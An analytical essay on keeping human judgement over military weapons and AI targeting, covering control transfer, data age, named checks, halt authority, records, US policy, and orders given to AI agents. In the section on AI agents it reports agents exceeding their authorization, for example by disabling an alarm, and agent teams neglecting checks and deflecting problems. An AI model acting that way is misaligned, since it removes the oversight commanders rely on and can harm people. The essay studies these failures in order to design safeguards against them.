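Flying instructors and students pass control of an aircraft in three steps. One offers the controls, the other accepts aloud, and the first confirms. Operators could pass control between consoles in a similar way. The operator giving up control would name the function, such as steering but not throttles, and the operator at the receiving station would accept it. Both screens would then prominently show who had it. The operator taking over would try the control and watch for a response.

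Different parts of this procedure would have helped in the McCain and Predator accidents. Nobody on the destroyer's bridge knew that steering control had moved, so they needed an announcement. The drone's pilot knew he had moved control to the other console, but he didn't know that a lever there had closed the fuel valve. He needed a console that blocked the transfer until the levers matched.

Asking for consent takes time, and in an emergency there may be nobody to give it, so the McCain's console had a mode that didn't require it. A reasonable compromise is to let the emergency station take control without consent but sound an alarm at both stations until somebody acknowledges it. This adds another alarm to a room that may already have too many. Crews will probably still heed it if such transfers are rare, but not if they happen every day.

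Training and written procedures reach existing ships sooner than redesigned equipment does, so the case for redesign is strongest for equipment not yet built, where a clear transfer of control costs little extra.

The rule also applies when control passes between a person and software. Some weapons have one mode in which an operator chooses the target and another in which the software does. An operator who wrongly believes the weapon is in the first mode has no reason to watch it closely.

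### Show the age, source and gaps of the data

A record should show when somebody last checked it, where the information came from, and what the sensors could not have detected. Gaps are the hardest to show, because a blank may mean that somebody looked and found nothing, that nobody looked, or that the sensor cannot detect what it was meant to find. At Arghandab, "no strobes" would have meant something different to the controller if the crew had been able to add that their pod could not detect strobes.

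A building's record needs separate dates for when its location and its use were last checked. If the record has only one date and an analyst confirms the location in 2025, the record looks current even if nobody has checked the use since 2012.

Tagging old records takes a lot of work, and a screen that shows every doubt about every object will be hard to read. Showing a record's age may not be enough if CNN's sources are right that commanders approved targets in Iran despite warnings about old data.

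A warning is more useful if it depends on the harm an error could do. An old record for a radar in open desert might need no further check, while an old record for a building within 200 metres of a school or houses would require a new satellite picture before anyone could approve it. Software could make this first selection from public maps. If 60 of 500 flagged sites were that close to civilians, and comparing each record with the new picture took ten minutes, one analyst could finish them in ten hours. An officer is also much more likely to examine 60 doubtful records than 500. The 200-metre limit is arbitrary and public maps contain mistakes, so the selection would miss some errors.

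### Name who performs each check

Somebody should assign each check to one person beforehand, set a deadline, and name a substitute in case that person is away. The assigned person has to do the check even if other people also look.

This counters diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in 1968 with students who heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it. The students were strangers in separate rooms, so the figures would not carry over to a trained staff, but the same pattern is recognisable at Minab and on the AWACS over Iraq.

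Officers should have to explain in writing why they override a warning about a target, not only why they reject a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 that is meant to get counter-drone weapons to units faster. It gives each approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must also sign an explanation, but the article mentions no such duty for one who approves it. If targeting rules required an explanation only for rejections, approval would be the easier choice whenever the evidence was doubtful.

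The named person may be blamed when something goes wrong, even if he lacked the time or information to do the check. The record must therefore allow "not done" as an entry. If an analyst with 200 targets and time to check 50 can't write it, he will probably sign for all 200, and the commander will think that someone has checked them. If he can write it, the commander must decide whether to wait or take the risk, and answer for that choice.

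### Let several people stop the action, and give them time

Several people should be able to suspend a firing sequence briefly, including juniors and people outside the control room who can see different information. On the Vincennes, an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, but he could only advise a captain who was busy with gunboats. If he had been able to suspend the firing sequence for 20 seconds, somebody would have had to check the aircraft's altitude again.

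If several people can stop an attack, each may leave it to the others. One person should therefore have the duty to stop a doubtful attack, while the rest have permission to do so. This is consistent with naming one person for each check.

More people with this power will catch more mistakes but also stop more sound attacks. Suppose that five people watch each of 1,000 planned attacks, of which five are mistaken. Each person independently notices a mistake half the time and wrongly stops 1 per cent of sound attacks. They will stop

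5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 4.8 mistaken attacks and 995 × (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 49 sound ones.

That is about ten unnecessary halts for each useful one. If the targets are buildings and each halt delays the attack by ten minutes, the halts do little harm. If they are incoming missiles, 49 missed interceptions could sink a ship. Fewer people should therefore be able to stop an action when delay would do more harm. On a ship under missile attack, only one or two people might have that authority.

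Hegseth's memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. That is fair, because halting a weapon can get people killed, just as a mistaken shot can. An enemy could also imitate a friendly voice on the radio to trigger a halt. A call from outside would therefore need authentication, but the crew of a targeted jet may not have time for it.

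Authority to halt a system does little good if there isn't enough time to use it, as happened on the Gettysburg. Designers also have to decide what the machine does after someone stops it. The Predator's pilot cut the link expecting the drone to climb and circle, but it could not do so without an engine. There may be no safe way to stop a missile in flight.

### Keep records of what person and machine each knew

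Investigators need the data the system received, the software version and settings, what each screen displayed, what each person said, and which buttons they pressed, all timed by the same clock. The system's data and the screen's contents need separate records because the person making the decision may never see information the computer holds. The Vincennes's tapes proved that the airliner was climbing, but nobody could recover what the captain and his adviser had selected on their consoles. The Chinook carried no recorders, and the families of its pilots waited seventeen years for the finding against the pilots to be set aside.

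Walker-Munro and Assaad point out that information in a human-machine team passes both ways, which makes it hard to say who made a decision. A record of the timing can help. If an officer identified a target before the software did, he made his own judgement, but if he accepted the software's label two seconds after it appeared, he probably did not.

An investigator can rerun the same version of an AI model with one item changed, such as the date on a record, and see whether its recommendation changes. Human witnesses cannot be tested this way. The test takes many runs because a model's answers vary from run to run. The model's explanation of its choice is weaker evidence, since it may not describe the process that produced the choice.

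Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. An investigator could learn from these records how a team made the software, but not what the software showed an operator at a given moment.

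Detailed recordings are a security risk if an enemy captures them, and operators may speak less freely if they expect a prosecutor to listen. Access rules like those for safety investigations would reduce that reluctance. But the military that made the mistake usually holds the recordings. At Minab, the investigators may have all the evidence they need, but outsiders can't see it. An independent body could keep a sealed copy, though a military at war would probably resist that.

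### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main U.S. policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

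Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected, does not need this review, even if software finds and ranks the targets. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks are also exempt if they target only equipment, not people. A successor to Patriot might fall under this exemption, although Patriot's errors in 2003 happened in this kind of defence. Exempt weapons still need testing, training and a legal review. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

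The directive covers parts of all six rules:

| Rule | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the object | Controls that trained operators can readily understand | How an operator confirms which target the system means |
| Transfer control visibly | Clear procedures to switch functions on and off, and feedback on the system's status | Transfers between consoles or operators |
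| Show age, source and gaps | Data sources that relevant staff can inspect | Whether the person deciding sees how old the data are |
| Name each check | Named offices that review the weapon | Who checks a particular target |
| Allow a halt | Supervised weapons that operators can stop before "unacceptable levels of damage" | How many people can halt it, and how long they have |
| Keep records | Auditable technology, and data collection after initial testing | What to keep from each attack |

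The directive's word "appropriate" is vague partly for a good reason, since a rule strict enough for bombing a town would be unworkable for stopping a torpedo. But a commander can't tell from the directive whether ten seconds is enough for a decision, or whether one operator can supervise 20 weapons. The directive could have kept the flexibility and still required each weapon's approval to state how much time a decision needs and how many weapons one operator can supervise.

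In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. If the Pentagon has issued the update, it does not appear to have published it. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". That definition sets no time limit, so a commander who suspends a weapon after it has hit the wrong building has arguably taken corrective action.

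The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April goes further. It envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But a person can monitor a system without making any decisions, so human monitoring does not ensure human judgement.

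The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require ways to supervise, interrupt and manually control automated systems, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the systems selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply evidence that accident counts lack. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that the systems work under realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

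Better wording will change little if the people building the systems don't apply it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's audit office of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once in use, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon office that helps teach staff those principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

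No international rule settles the question either. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that a United Nations expert group agreed in September that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but removed references to traceability and predictability from its text. In November the member states agreed only to two more years of talks, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

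The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as a weapon. They are right that the important choice may be made before any drone takes off. But their definition of an autonomous weapon still requires that no operator intervene further, so software that proposes targets for officers to approve might be exempt from the senior review. The strike on Minab began with a list of such proposals. An officer needs the same information whether or not the software meets the definition.

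### Orders to AI agents in ordinary language

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps on its own, often by using other programs. A commander can give it an order in ordinary words, which saves time but brings back the ambiguity of speech. Suppose a commander tells an agent to "clear the drones off the northern route" before a convoy arrives. He may want his own surveillance drones moved or the enemy's shot down, and if the agent only repeats his words, he can't tell which it will do.

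A better reply lists what the agent will act on, what it will do and what it will not do. For example, the agent might say that it will recall surveillance drones 11 to 14 by six o'clock and will not engage any aircraft. The commander can see at once whether that is what he meant, and he does not have to answer unnecessary questions.

Misunderstood permissions can be more dangerous than misunderstood tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI described how some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized. An order such as "Get the system working again" leaves it unclear whether the agent may disable an alarm to do so. One precaution is to keep permissions in a separate list that the agent can't change, and to have other software block any action not on the list. The commander will then have to decide beforehand what to allow, and the agent will sometimes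 stop when a sensible person would have carried on. A capable model might often guess the commander's wishes correctly without a list, but when it guesses wrong, the commander may not find out until it has acted.

The Pentagon says it is building a network of AI agents to support commanders, NDTV's report adds. Each time one agent passes work to another, it may leave out a restriction. If each transfer preserves the restriction 98 per cent of the time, an order that passes through five of them will lose it in

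1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent of cases.

Sending the commander's original order with every part of the task would help, because the last agent could then read the restriction for itself.

Agents in a team, like people, can also leave checking to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied teams of individually safety-trained agents. On software and consulting tasks, the teams acted less safely than a single agent, largely because their members checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

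These results directly support naming who performs each check, and they come from an experiment rather than an accident. They don't show that the same remedy would work in a command post, where the data may be false and an enemy may be trying to deceive the agents. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its teammates may make the same mistakes, so a different model or source of data would make it a more useful check. Because nobody can discipline software, a person still has to answer for whether the safety lead did its job.

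### Taking the human out of fast decisions

A rival proposal is to remove people from tasks they do badly. A person who has a minute to judge a symbol on a screen may delay the decision without adding much judgement. Bondar and Mande argue that operators cannot keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions in a war fought largely by drones. They note that a single Ukrainian or Russian attack drone can occupy three to six people, and that jamming the radio link makes most drones useless. Mother Jones reported that many drones in that war already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres. The US Army wants autonomous fires by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

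Good evidence supports part of this, since the best software far outperformed people in the Air Force's planning trial. Removing crews from dangerous places also saves lives. Bondar and Mande describe an April 2026 search that used 155 aircraft to look for two airmen shot down over Iran.

The usual reply is that removing the operator moves the error to other people. Long before the Patriot crew saw the symbol, programmers had set the criteria that made a descending Tornado look like a missile. If the battery had fired automatically, the error would still have killed the Tornado's two crew members, and the people who wrote the criteria and decided when to switch the system on would have been more clearly responsible.

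Moving the error from crews to software also changes how it spreads. Suppose that crews wrongly fire on 2 in every 1,000 friendly aircraft, roughly at random, while software wrongly fires on 1 in 1,000, but always on the same rare type of aircraft. Over 10,000 friendly flights, the crews would fire on 20 aircraft and the software on 10, so the software is better on average. But if those 10 aircraft fly in one formation, the software will fire on all of them within minutes. Engineers can then correct every copy of the software at once, which retraining cannot do for crews, but someone must first notice the error and have the authority to switch off every battery. Human judgement is still necessary in this case, but at a higher level of command and over minutes or hours instead of seconds.

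Testing will not find all such errors beforehand. Wang and Pinto cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive billions of miles to establish how safe it is. Roads change little from year to year, but an enemy will look for whatever the software gets wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of his company's models partly because he thought frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He was judging the models of the time, and he added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence.

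Bondar and Mande reply that waiting also has a disadvantage, because Russia learns from every engagement. They are probably right, but they also write that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, so it isn't clear how far ahead Russia is. Their proposal to build up experience in exercises, where a wrong classification kills nobody, seems sensible whatever one thinks of autonomous weapons.

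Speed is a strong reason to automate approval when a missile is approaching a ship, but a weak one for most other targets. The building in Minab had been there for years, and waiting another ten minutes would not have changed its supposed military value. People had little time for each target because the process was fast. Automating their approval would have removed the last people who might have looked at a new picture.

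Even where speed justifies automatic fire, someone has to decide how many friendly aircraft the system may wrongly shoot down to stop one more missile. A crew makes that choice in about a minute, without stating it. With an automatic system, someone has to make it in advance and has time to examine the evidence, which ought to produce a better decision. But the choice may be entered as a number in a settings file by an engineer who doesn't realise it is a rule of engagement, so a commander should have to approve the number and sign for it.
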